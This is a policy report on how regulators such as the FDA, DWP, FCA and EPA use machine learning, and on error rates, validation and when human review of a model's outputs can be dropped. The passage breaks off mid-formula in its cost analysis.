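# The reliability of machine learning in high-stakes regulatory decisions

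## What do regulators decide, and where does machine learning come in?

Regulators and other public agencies decide which medicines may go on sale, who receives a state benefit, and which firms face an inspection or a fine. These decisions are high-stakes because a wrong one can damage someone's health or take away their income. Machine learning, in which a computer program works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, now plays a part in many of them. Sometimes it produces part of the evidence. More often it helps agency staff to read, sort and prioritise, and in a few cases its output takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

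At present, a person is nearly always involved before a model's output affects the outcome, through either case-by-case review or human sign-off. In case-by-case review, a person examines each output before it takes effect. In human sign-off, a named person approves the decision and is accountable for it, whether or not they examined it closely. An agency that wants to give up case-by-case review has to know how often the model errs and who is harmed by its errors, both of which depend heavily on the type of decision.

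### Three kinds of decision

In product approval, a regulator makes one decision about a product that many people will use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only a few dozen new drugs in a typical year, each after months of work on a large dossier. A regulator can withdraw an approval, but it cannot undo the harm to people who have already taken the product, and that harm may take years to appear. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A wrong refusal is even harder to detect, because there is no record of the patients the medicine would have helped.

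Decisions on individual entitlement are far more numerous. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays more than 23 million people and spent £290.8 billion on benefits in 2024-25, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The agency can correct most mistakes by paying arrears or claiming money back, but by then a family may already have gone two months without rent money. Claimants notice at once if they wrongly get nothing but have little reason to complain if they get too much, so agencies tend to find overpayments through audits and reviews. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.5 billion in 2024-25, or 3.3% of benefit spending.

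In supervision and enforcement, an agency first chooses whom to look at and later decides whether that firm or person broke a rule. Only the finding or the penalty is binding, so only that is a regulatory decision in the strict sense, but the choice of target determines who can face a penalty at all. Agencies have a vast amount of data to work with. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, takes in a billion rows of market data a day, according to its chief executive's June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. A needless inspection wastes some time and money, and a firm can appeal a fine but not the bad publicity. A false alarm comes to light when the inspector finds nothing, but an offender whom nobody visits may never be discovered, and the agency's own records will then list that offender among the firms with no known violation.

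### Three roles for a model

The evidence submitted to a regulator for any of these decisions can come partly from a model. FDA (2026) notes that manufacturers and researchers increasingly use such methods to develop drugs and medical devices. One example is AIM-NASH, which scores microscope images of liver biopsies. In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency accepted it for use in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. A pathologist reads each slide with the model's help, and the score helps determine whether a patient in the trial has improved. The regulator receives trial results based on many such scores, alongside much other evidence, and can ask for a second reading of the slides if something looks wrong.

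Tools that an agency's own staff use are far more common. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run a model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. An advance is a repayable sum that supports a new claimant until the first regular payment. DWP calls the model a supervised classifier, which means it has learned from past cases with known outcomes. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model scores requests before any money is paid. Those with the highest risk of fraud go to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them.

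The important thing about a tool of this sort is its context of use, which means the specific question it helps to answer and the part its output plays in the decision. DWP has another model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's October 2026 press release, *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, gives DWP's estimate that the project keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears. The two models may be technically similar, but a false alarm from the child maintenance model leads to an unnecessary phone call offering help, while one from the advances model puts an honest person who is short of money under suspicion of fraud.

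Regulators have allowed a few products to act alone. The standard example is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in a year, with no clinician interpreting the images. Its outputs are medical findings, not regulatory decisions, but with a single decision about the product the FDA accepted a very large number of later results that no person would check individually. This is much closer to trusting a model without review than anything the agencies below are doing with their own tools.

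### Agency use in 2026

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". FDA adopted the new terms for its public documents on 16 November. The order defines them as the same technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the federal term also covers tools such as document search.

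The FDA has gone furthest in giving its staff a general-purpose system. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a large language model (LLM), which is a model trained on text to read, summarise and write documents. Elsa was meant to speed up the review of clinical trial protocols, summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels and identify which sites to inspect first. Staff had to gather documents and load them into early versions by hand. On 6 May 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0, which has custom agents (LLM-based programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), and HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 sources of application and submission data (FDA, 2026). The agency's chief AI officer said that Elsa "sits on top of our data".

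*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes how reviewers can now query together records that used to sit in several systems. A reviewer of a new surgical implant, for example, may need earlier submissions, the files on similar devices, the clinical trial evidence and the database of reported malfunctions. The same arrangement lets one faulty retrieval spread through a review, and Athni notes that some staff found fabricated studies in the output of the first version. The FDA responds that its experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. This statement describes policy and includes no measurement of how thoroughly busy reviewers check.

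It is hard to say how much of the FDA's work now passes through such tools. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee in April that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. According to the same briefing, officials told a conference of food and drug lawyers that AI makes no regulatory decisions at the agency today, but they would not rule it out for the future. AI does help to pick low-risk facilities for a trial of shorter, one-day inspections, so a dangerous plant wrongly classed as low-risk could get less scrutiny. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer, who drove the programme, had all left by July, after a year in which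 the number of AI uses the agency reported rose by 148%.

In Britain, the FCA has announced that it plans to become an "agentic regulator". National Law Review (2026) describes its plans so far, drawing on a speech by the FCA's chief data officer. The FCA will begin supervising about 60,000 legal and accounting firms for anti-money-laundering compliance in 2028, and is building tools to monitor them. It is also working on a "market first responder", an agent that would monitor roughly 9,000 smaller firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. In June the chief executive spoke only of exploring this idea, but it was in development by the time of the 19 October speech covered in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The stated aim is to free human supervisors for harder work, which suggests that many of the 9,000 firms will deal mostly with the agent.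 It remains unclear what the agent may do on its own authority beyond raising an alert. The Competition and Markets Authority already scans public tender data for patterns typical of bid-rigging, and says such tools complement legal and economic analysis but don't replace it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), by contrast, has to publish an inventory of its AI uses. *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), written by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig for the National Law Review, examines that inventory. Many of the 82 numbered entries concern scheduling, comparing documents or answering helpdesk questions. EPA classes only one deployed use as high-impact, a model trained on past compliance records that ranks large producers of hazardous waste for inspection and enforcement. A second high-impact use, not yet deployed,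 would search documents, photographs and videos for violations of lead paint rules, and EPA intends it eventually to draft enforcement actions. EPA presumes that a third use, a pilot that picks out segments of surveillance video for investigators, is high-impact but has not formally classed it that way.

The count is small partly because of how "high-impact" is defined. One EPA region is testing generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies, but the agency does not class this use as high-impact because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Yet a summary that omits an objection can affect a rule as much as a ranking can affect an inspection plan.

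Finally, DWP is testing a model that helps to choose which Universal Credit claims go into Targeted Case Review, in which staff and contractors check existing claims for mistakes and fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. DWP keeps some of the selection criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's answer of 22 October 2026 that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the advances model does refer requests to a caseworker, and the model on trial would refer claims to a reviewer. The MP had asked for the number of referrals, the share that proved correct, and a breakdown by protected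 characteristics such as age or disability. The answer included none of these figures, which anyone judging such a model would need.

### What an error rate means

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition being looked for. The agency uses a model with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the fraudulent claims, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it does not flag 95% of the honest ones.

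| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model catches 180 of the 200 frauds. It also flags 5% of the honest claims, and because honest claims are so numerous, that small percentage comes to 490 people. Of the 670 flagged claims, then, only 180 are fraudulent, or 27%. This last share is the positive predictive value, and it is what a caseworker who opens a flagged file most needs to know. In general:

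positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, and it is the figure that vendors and press releases tend to quote. Here it is 180 plus 9,310 out of 10,000, or 94.9%. An agency that used no model and flagged nobody would catch no fraud but still score 98%, because it would be right about all 9,800 honest claims.

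Accuracy can barely change while the share of flags that are correct changes greatly. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 20%, accuracy falls to 94.0%, yet 82% of flags are correct. At a base rate of 0.2%, accuracy rises to 95.0%, but only 3.5% of flags are correct, so nearly everyone flagged is innocent. An agency that tests a model on a sample with many known frauds and then runs it on ordinary claims can miss this drop in the share of correct flags.

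Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model mostly misses fraud or wrongly flags honest claims, a difference that would matter to any agency. A second model could catch only 20 of the 200 frauds, wrongly flag 330 honest claims, and still be right 94.9% of the time.

The harm these errors do depends on what happens after a file is flagged, which none of these figures measure. If a caseworker reads all 670 flagged files carefully, the 490 honest claimants face a delay and perhaps an unpleasant interview. If a flag stops payment automatically, they lose their income, even though the model is just as accurate. The 20 missed frauds go undetected either way, because a caseworker who sees only flagged files won't see them.

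The same terms apply almost unchanged to supervision, with a hazardous-waste site that breaks the rules in place of the fraudulent claim. They fit product approval less well, because a regulator rules on too few drugs, and the drugs differ too much, for the sensitivity of its decisions to mean much. The relevant error rates there are those of a model used to produce the evidence, such as one that scores biopsies, and the regulator has to work out how much the model's errors could have biased the trial's result.

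The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, has pointed out that only 21% of Targeted Case Reviews find a payment error. This is the yield of the review programme, not the accuracy of the model on trial. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives the same percentage, with 243,600 incorrect claims, including underpayments, in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. The National Audit Office found only one machine learning model in live use at DWP that October, the one for advances, so most or all of the incorrect claims must have been chosen for review in other ways. The yield had fallen from 32% to 20% over three years as the programme grew.

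Even as a measure of the programme, the number should be compared with a base rate. When DWP checked a random sample of claims for its 2024-25 statistics, it found 24% of them incorrect, against 20% of the cases under review that year. Taken at face value, these figures mean that choosing claims at random would have found errors more often. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error above 10p and the reviews target larger sums. That is a fair reply, so the 20% cannot show whether the targeting is good or bad. It does show that about four in five reviews were of people whose claims were correct. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review, and their account raises serious questions about whether the process stays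 fair at this scale.

DWP instead says the advances model is about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. How accurate that makes the model depends on how common fraud is. If 2% of requests were fraudulent, a threefold improvement would still leave about 94 of every 100 flagged applicants innocent. The true rate is very uncertain. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's fairness assessment, puts fraud and error in advances between zero and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid. Staff have rejected around 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them, but the rejection rate is unknown without the number of requests referred, and the count doesn't show how many frauds the model missed.

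An average can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. According to Trendall, DWP found that claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, but their referrals were less likely to prove correct, so the positive predictive value was lower for them. Non-UK nationals were also more likely to be referred, but caseworkers rejected referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at the same rate. Both comparisons use the caseworker's decision as the reference standard (the answer treated as correct when a model is tested), so any mistakes by caseworkers affect the comparisons too.

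According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, FDA officials put the accuracy of AI-assisted redaction, which blacks out trade secrets before the agency releases documents to the public, at 98%. Most words need no redaction, so if the 98% is the share of words handled correctly, a tool that blacked out nothing might score nearly as well. If it is the share of confidential passages that the tool found (its sensitivity), one trade secret in fifty would reach competitors unless staff caught it first.

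## What must be shown before a regulator relies on a model?

Drug companies were sending the FDA evidence produced by machine learning for years before the agency wrote down what it wanted to know about the models. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. The FDA drew on that experience in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies.

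The draft's central idea is credibility, which means trust in a model's performance in one particular context of use. A company has to establish that trust with evidence. The FDA took the draft's main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. The draft covers models that produce evidence on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery or office work such as drafting a submission. Its recommendations are for companies, so it sets no conditions for the FDA's own use of Elsa.

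### The FDA's seven steps

The first step is to state the question the model will help answer. The FDA's example is an invented drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose, although some turned out to be at low risk. The company now wants a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory values, so they can go home. The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and need no hospital monitoring.

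The second step is to define the context of use, including any other evidence that will help to answer the question. For Drug A, there is no other evidence, so the model alone determines who goes home.

In the third step, the company assesses the model's risk, which the FDA defines as the possibility that its output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The assessment combines separate ratings of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, including how likely the harm is. In the Drug A example, both ratings are high, and so is the model's risk, because nothing else informs the decision and someone wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment.

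The FDA's other hypothetical product, Drug B, is an injectable medicine in multidose vials, and an AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial. A wrong volume can cause a medication error, so the decision consequence is high too. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing the batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

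A company can thus lower a model's risk without improving the model, by adding evidence that doesn't depend on it. The amount of protection varies. Sampling will probably catch a machine that underfills a whole batch, but it will usually miss a single bad vial. A human reviewer also adds evidence, but only if they form their own view of each case in practice instead of copying the model's answer. When a person is part of the process, the FDA recommends that the company test the person and the model together, not only the model by itself.

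The two ratings are also useful for decisions that the FDA's draft doesn't cover. When DWP's model flags a request for a benefit advance, a caseworker reviews the information and decides, so on paper the model has limited influence. But the model's score alone determines that an unflagged request doesn't get this extra review.

The fourth step, a plan for establishing credibility, takes the most work. The company describes the model, its training data, how people labelled those data, and why the data suit the context of use. It then says how it will test the finished model on data not used in development, for example from a different clinical trial or health system. It should also describe the reference standard and how well that standard performs, and give a confidence interval with every performance figure. The FDA may want very little of this for a low-risk model, but all of it and more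 for a high-risk one.

The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results along with any departures from it. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency beforehand. Agreeing on the tests in advance makes it harder for a company to report only the favorable results.

In the seventh step, the company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously or train on more data, put controls in place, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use.

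None of the seven steps contains a numerical pass mark. The FDA says only that the criteria should be stricter for models with higher risk. A single pass mark would not suit every model, as some invented figures for Drug A show. Of 400 participants, 20 would have the reaction. The model correctly flags 18 of them to stay in hospital, a sensitivity of 90%, and correctly clears 304 of the other 380 to go home, a specificity of 80%. Of the 306 people sent home, 99.3% are safe, but two have a life-threatening reaction outside hospital. The same sensitivity might be acceptable in a model that spots underfilled vials.

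The drawback is that each company has to agree with the FDA on how much error is acceptable, mostly in confidential meetings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies had to meet the same standard. Vendors also can't truthfully advertise a model as accurate enough for the FDA, because the draft doesn't set a required level of accuracy.

The FDA guidance is also still a draft. The US health department's guidance database listed it as one in late July 2026, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would contain only recommendations. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that the FDA drug centre's July agenda added a planned document on assuring AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. It is uncertain how fast any of this will move. Tala Fakhouri, whom the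 2025 draft names as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the FDA's agency-wide work on AI.

The FDA's approach has support in Europe. In January 2026 it published ten principles for AI in drug development jointly with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), as Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, describes. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists them:

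- human-centric design
- a risk-based approach
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- multidisciplinary expertise
- data governance and documentation
- good practice in model design and development
- risk-based performance assessment
- life cycle management
- clear, essential information

These are much more general than the seven steps. A company that wants to sell a drug on both continents at least knows that both agencies will first ask what the model is for and what happens if it is wrong.

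### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A model can predict well and still fail to measure what an agency thinks it measures. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of validity that an institution has to establish. Construct validity means that the output measures the property it is supposed to measure. Internal validity, a term they use more broadly than its usual causal sense, means that the evidence supports the claimed relationship in the setting where researchers studied it. External validity means that the relationship also holds for the people, places, times and working practices to which the agency will apply the model.

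A hiring model might predict how long applicants would stay in a job. An employer who sees a low score might conclude that the applicant lacks diligence and reject them. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the score does not measure diligence.

Enforcement agencies face this problem when they train a model on their own records. Suppose that inspectors have recorded violations at 10% of plants in the north of a country and 5% in the south. A record depends on two things:

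recorded violation rate = true violation rate × share of violations that inspectors detect

Suppose inspection records show violations at 10% of northern plants and 5% of southern plants. If inspectors detect every violation, northern plants are twice as likely to break the rules. The same records would also result if 20% of plants broke the rules in both regions and inspectors detected half of the violations in the north and a quarter in the south. A model could predict the records perfectly in either case, so a regulator can't tell from its accuracy which is true. In the second case, sending more inspectors north would be a mistake, but the violations they found there would seem to justify it.

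More data of the same kind can't settle the matter. Mukundan and colleagues put this in general terms. If *o* is what the agency observes and *z* is the hidden fact it cares about, then any joint account of the two has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The records determine p(o), the distribution of observations, but they do not constrain q(z | o), the link from observations to the hidden fact. To constrain it, the agency must add an assumption or a different kind of evidence. In the example, thorough inspections of randomly chosen plants in both regions would provide the evidence needed.

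Internal validity fails when something other than the proposed explanation accounts for the pattern. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that treats test scores as a measure of academic potential. Students from better schools tend to have higher scores, and their schooling also helps them at university in other ways. A model that omits school quality therefore attributes part of its effect to test scores. The distortion equals the separate effect of school quality multiplied by the average increase in school quality per extra test point. The model may still predict well, but when a student from a worse school gets a low score, the university takes it as a sign of low academic potential.

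Models can also do well in tests by using shortcuts, cues that have nothing to do with the disease. Mukundan and colleagues cite research on X-ray images in which performance varied between hospitals for this reason. Splitting one dataset at random into training and test sets doesn't reveal the problem, because both sets contain the same cues. This is a strong reason to test on data from a different trial or health system, as the FDA's draft suggests.

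Their example for external validity is the detection of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The construct is sound because the disease leaves visible signs that eye specialists can grade. But a good result on stored photographs doesn't show that the model can guide referrals in a clinic with blurrier pictures and different patients.

Mukundan and colleagues partly accept the objection that this asks too much of an agency that only needs a forecast. A symptom is useful for diagnosis even though it is an effect of the disease and not its cause. So an agency that uses a score only to decide which files to open first has less to prove than one that treats the score as evidence about a claimant's honesty. But a caseworker who sees a score meant only for ordering files can easily start treating it as evidence about the claimant's honesty.

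### AIM-NASH and the pathologist

The liver-biopsy tool AIM-NASH is an example of what regulators have accepted in practice. Trials of MASH treatments depend on biopsies to decide who can take part and to judge whether patients have improved. Under the standard scoring system, a pathologist grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4. Specialists often disagree about the grades, and the usual remedy, a consensus of three independent pathologists, is slow.

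Disagreement also makes a drug look less effective. Suppose a drug truly improves the biopsies of 30% of patients and a placebo 15%. If readers recognise improvement with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the trial will record improvement in 31% and 20.5%. In general:

recorded difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Here the true difference of 15 points appears as only 10.5, and the trial needs more than twice as many patients to detect it. More consistent reading could therefore help the tool give clearer evidence from trials with fewer patients, as the EMA expects.

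PathAI, the company behind the tool, trained it on more than 100,000 annotations that 59 pathologists had made on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. No blood test or scan gives the true grade of a biopsy, so researchers used the consensus of expert pathologists as the reference standard for testing the tool. The tests therefore measure agreement with experts, including agreement with any errors the experts share.

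The FDA (2025) based its decision on a comparison in which pathologists who used the tool and those who worked without it agreed with the expert consensus to a similar degree. PathAI (2025) makes larger claims, citing the EMA's opinion and a validation study by Pulaski and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. It reports validation on more than 1,400 trial biopsies, with results superior to those of individual experts for ballooning, inflammation and the criteria for trial entry and treatment success. For fat and fibrosis, it claims only non-inferiority to the average individual pathologist.

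A method is non-inferior if it is worse than its comparator by no more than a margin fixed in advance. For example, if the average pathologist matches the consensus on 70% of slides and the margin is ten points, a tool that truly matches it on 62% could pass. The two agencies' announcements don't give the margin, and neither does the company's. The omission matters most for fibrosis, the grade that best predicts whether a patient's liver will fail. PathAI also calls the tool "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", which is a stronger claim than the FDA's finding that assisted readers did about as well as individual ones.

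The company's claim of 100% repeatability is easier to believe but less impressive, because the EMA qualified a locked version of the model, which nobody may modify, and a fixed program can readily give the same image the same score every time. It will also repeat its mistakes. If those mistakes affect the treated and untreated groups equally, they mostly hide some of the drug's benefit. But a drug could do nothing for the disease and still change how liver tissue looks under the microscope, so that the model's specificity falls from 90% to 80% in treated patients only. If 15% of patients truly improved in both groups, the trial would record improvement in 29% of patients on the drug and 20.5% on placebo. The drug would seem to work, and running the software again would not reveal the error.

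For each biopsy, a pathologist must look at both the whole slide image and the tool's scores, then accept or reject the scores. The pathologist is fully responsible for the final reading. This is both case-by-case review and human sign-off. The EMA accepted readings verified by one expert in place of a consensus of three, so the tool saves the work of two readers.

The main reason to keep a pathologist as the last reader is that the decisions rest on evidence about readings that a pathologist had checked. Using the scores unchecked would be a new context of use, with much higher model influence, and PathAI would have to test the model without a pathologist's review. A pathologist may also notice a damaged slide, or tissue unlike any in the nine training trials, though it is less certain how reliably a busy one would do so.

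Qualification also carries over between trials. According to PathAI, companies can use the tool for its accepted purpose without resubmitting the supporting evidence. But the EMA says major changes to the model may require a new qualification.

### Chemistry, banking and aviation

Drug regulators were accepting computer predictions long before AIM-NASH. Medicines contain traces of impurities left over from manufacture, and some chemicals damage DNA. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a substance and counts the mutants. ICH M7, a guideline agreed by drug regulators and industry through the International Council for Harmonisation, often allows a company to predict the result from the impurity's chemical structure instead of running the test.

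The company has to use two complementary methods. One applies chemists' rules about structures known to react with DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither method flags the impurity, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. If either method raises a relevant concern, the company can run the Ames test or keep the impurity below a safe limit. An expert can review any prediction when warranted, and this review is most useful when the two methods conflict or a result is unclear.

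Using a second method helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If each method misses 20% of mutagenic chemicals, both will miss only 4% when their misses are unrelated, but 20% when they miss the same chemicals. Pairing a method based on written rules with a statistical one is meant to make their mistakes differ, although both rely on much the same past Ames tests.

ICH M7 also expects the models to follow five principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2004. A model should have:

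1. a defined endpoint, meaning a clear statement of what it predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability, meaning the kinds of chemical it can handle
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits known data, how robust it is, and how well it predicts new cases
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

The third principle, a defined domain, is important because it lets users tell when a type of molecule was not in the model's training data. The model should not return a reassuring "negative" for such a molecule. A domain is much harder to define for an LLM, which will answer almost any question. Mutagenicity is also unusually well suited to modelling because the question is narrow, the mechanism is well understood and there are decades of test results. This is probably why regulators accept predictions from two programs as sufficient for an impurity, but still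 want a pathologist to look at every liver biopsy.

Bank supervisors let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. In Britain, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since May 2024, requires these banks to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them. The Federal Reserve and another US regulator had set the pattern in 2011 with guidance that called for "effective challenge" by people with the knowledge and standing to get a model changed. The Basel Committee's international standards also set something close to a pass mark. A bank compares each day's trading result with a loss that its model predicts will be exceeded on only 1% of days, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Up to four times is acceptable. Beyond that the capital requirement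 rises, reaching its maximum at ten. This test is practical because the bank learns its actual result every day. A drug regulator may wait years to find out whether a model was right, and a benefits agency may never learn which of the claims it paid were fraudulent.

Aviation regulators can usually ask a developer to trace each piece of software back to a written requirement. That doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this in a concept paper of March 2024, and in November 2025 it began consulting on formal specifications. The developer has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the training and test data cover those conditions and that the system still performs well on new data and on the aircraft's hardware. Aviation also has numerical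 limits on how often dangerous failures may happen. The concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later.

### What regulators are still working out

The FDA wants to extend the use of computer predictions well beyond impurities. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on "new approach methodologies", which include computer models, cell-based tests and organ chips that can replace or reduce animal tests. According to the National Law Review, the agency wants to know which decision the method supports, whether it reflects the relevant human biology, whether its results are reliable and reproducible, and whether it performs well enough for its role. Formal validation isn't always necessary. A method that suits its purpose can count as one piece of evidence among several.

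An FDA rule issued in September 2026 replaces many references to animal studies in the agency's regulations with the broader term "nonclinical", which expressly covers computer modelling. It takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the agency to withdraw it. The agency also publishes a database of past uses of such methods, but warns that an entry isn't general approval. A company with a new molecule must still show that the model works for that kind of molecule and for the question it is being used to answer.

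The FDA is less flexible about drug factories. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) discusses a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. The FDA told the manufacturer that an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Read literally, that is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own Drug B example, in which a camera system checks every vial and people measure only a sample. The letter may well apply only to software that writes documents or gives advice. It doesn't state whether a well-tested tool needs less review than an untested one, so staff who could be held responsible for a violation will have little reason to try reviewing less.

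Agents raise a further problem because a faulty process can produce a result that looks correct. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, give the example of an agent that recommends hospitals for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past recruitment, but the information passed between them omits current capacity, so the ranking is misleading. After mapping existing standards and interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that current guidance covers data quality, documentation and monitoring fairly well but doesn't specify how to limit an agent's freedom of action or reconstruct what it did.

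The researchers propose testing an agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final output, and asking for more evidence when the agent has more autonomy or its actions are harder to reverse. Most of them work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, which have a commercial interest in workable rules. They have tried the framework on four tasks, but acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether different assessors using it would reach the same conclusions.

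*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of August 2026, covers devices based on AI that produces new text, images or other content. The paper notes that the FDA has usually relied on tests with a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but a device that can discuss anything with a patient may have too many possible inputs and outputs to sample representatively. It proposes rating risk on two scales, one running from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other from limited to severe consequences.

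The FDA is considering a competency assessment, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, instead of exhaustive testing. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes two stages. The first uses benchmarks to test clinical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and handling of unfamiliar cases, with extra tests for agents. The second confirms the results in real or near-real clinical conditions. Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) reports that the assessment would cover the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying general-purpose model. A model that does well in a laboratory's own tests could therefore still fail as part of a particular device.

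A licensing exam is a less reliable test of a language model than of a doctor. It covers only a small part of what a doctor will meet in practice, but examiners have long experience of people and can assume that a candidate who handles a difficult heart case will also notice that the notes belong to someone else. A model may manage the first and miss the second, so its score is weaker evidence about anything the exam didn't cover, which is again a question of construct validity. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, whereas a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

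According to Mintz, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might periodically repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. That could be reasonable for a device that explains test results in plain language, but if a device adjusts doses by itself, some errors would be found only after they had affected the first patients. None of this is policy yet. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA attached 26 questions to it and took comments until 19 October 2026.

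## How low must the error rate be, and how many cases prove it?

The FDA's draft guidance sets no maximum error rate, but an agency that wants to stop reviewing a model's outputs needs one. It can calculate that rate from the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake.

### What an error costs

Suppose that dropping case-by-case review saves an agency S per case, and that each wrong decision does C worth of harm. With review, a share h of decisions are wrong, so the average case costs S + hC. Without it, the machine gets a share m wrong, and the average case costs mC. Dropping review is worthwhile only if mC is no greater than S + hC, which means

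m − h ≤ S ÷ C

If S is $50 and C is $100,000, the machine's error rate may exceed that of the reviewed process by at most 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Over 10,000 cases, the agency saves $500,000 on review, and five extra errors cost the same amount.

A lot depends on what the agency includes in C. The agency keeps the saving, while most of the harm falls on the claimant who loses a home or the patient who takes a dangerous drug. An agency that counted only its own cost of handling an appeal, say $1,000, would conclude that the machine may err five percentage points more often than the reviewed process. An agency can also easily set h too low, because h includes the machine errors that reviewers miss.

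Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals rarely cost the same. Let x be the extra wrongful refusals and y the extra wrongful approvals, each as a share of all cases. The condition becomes

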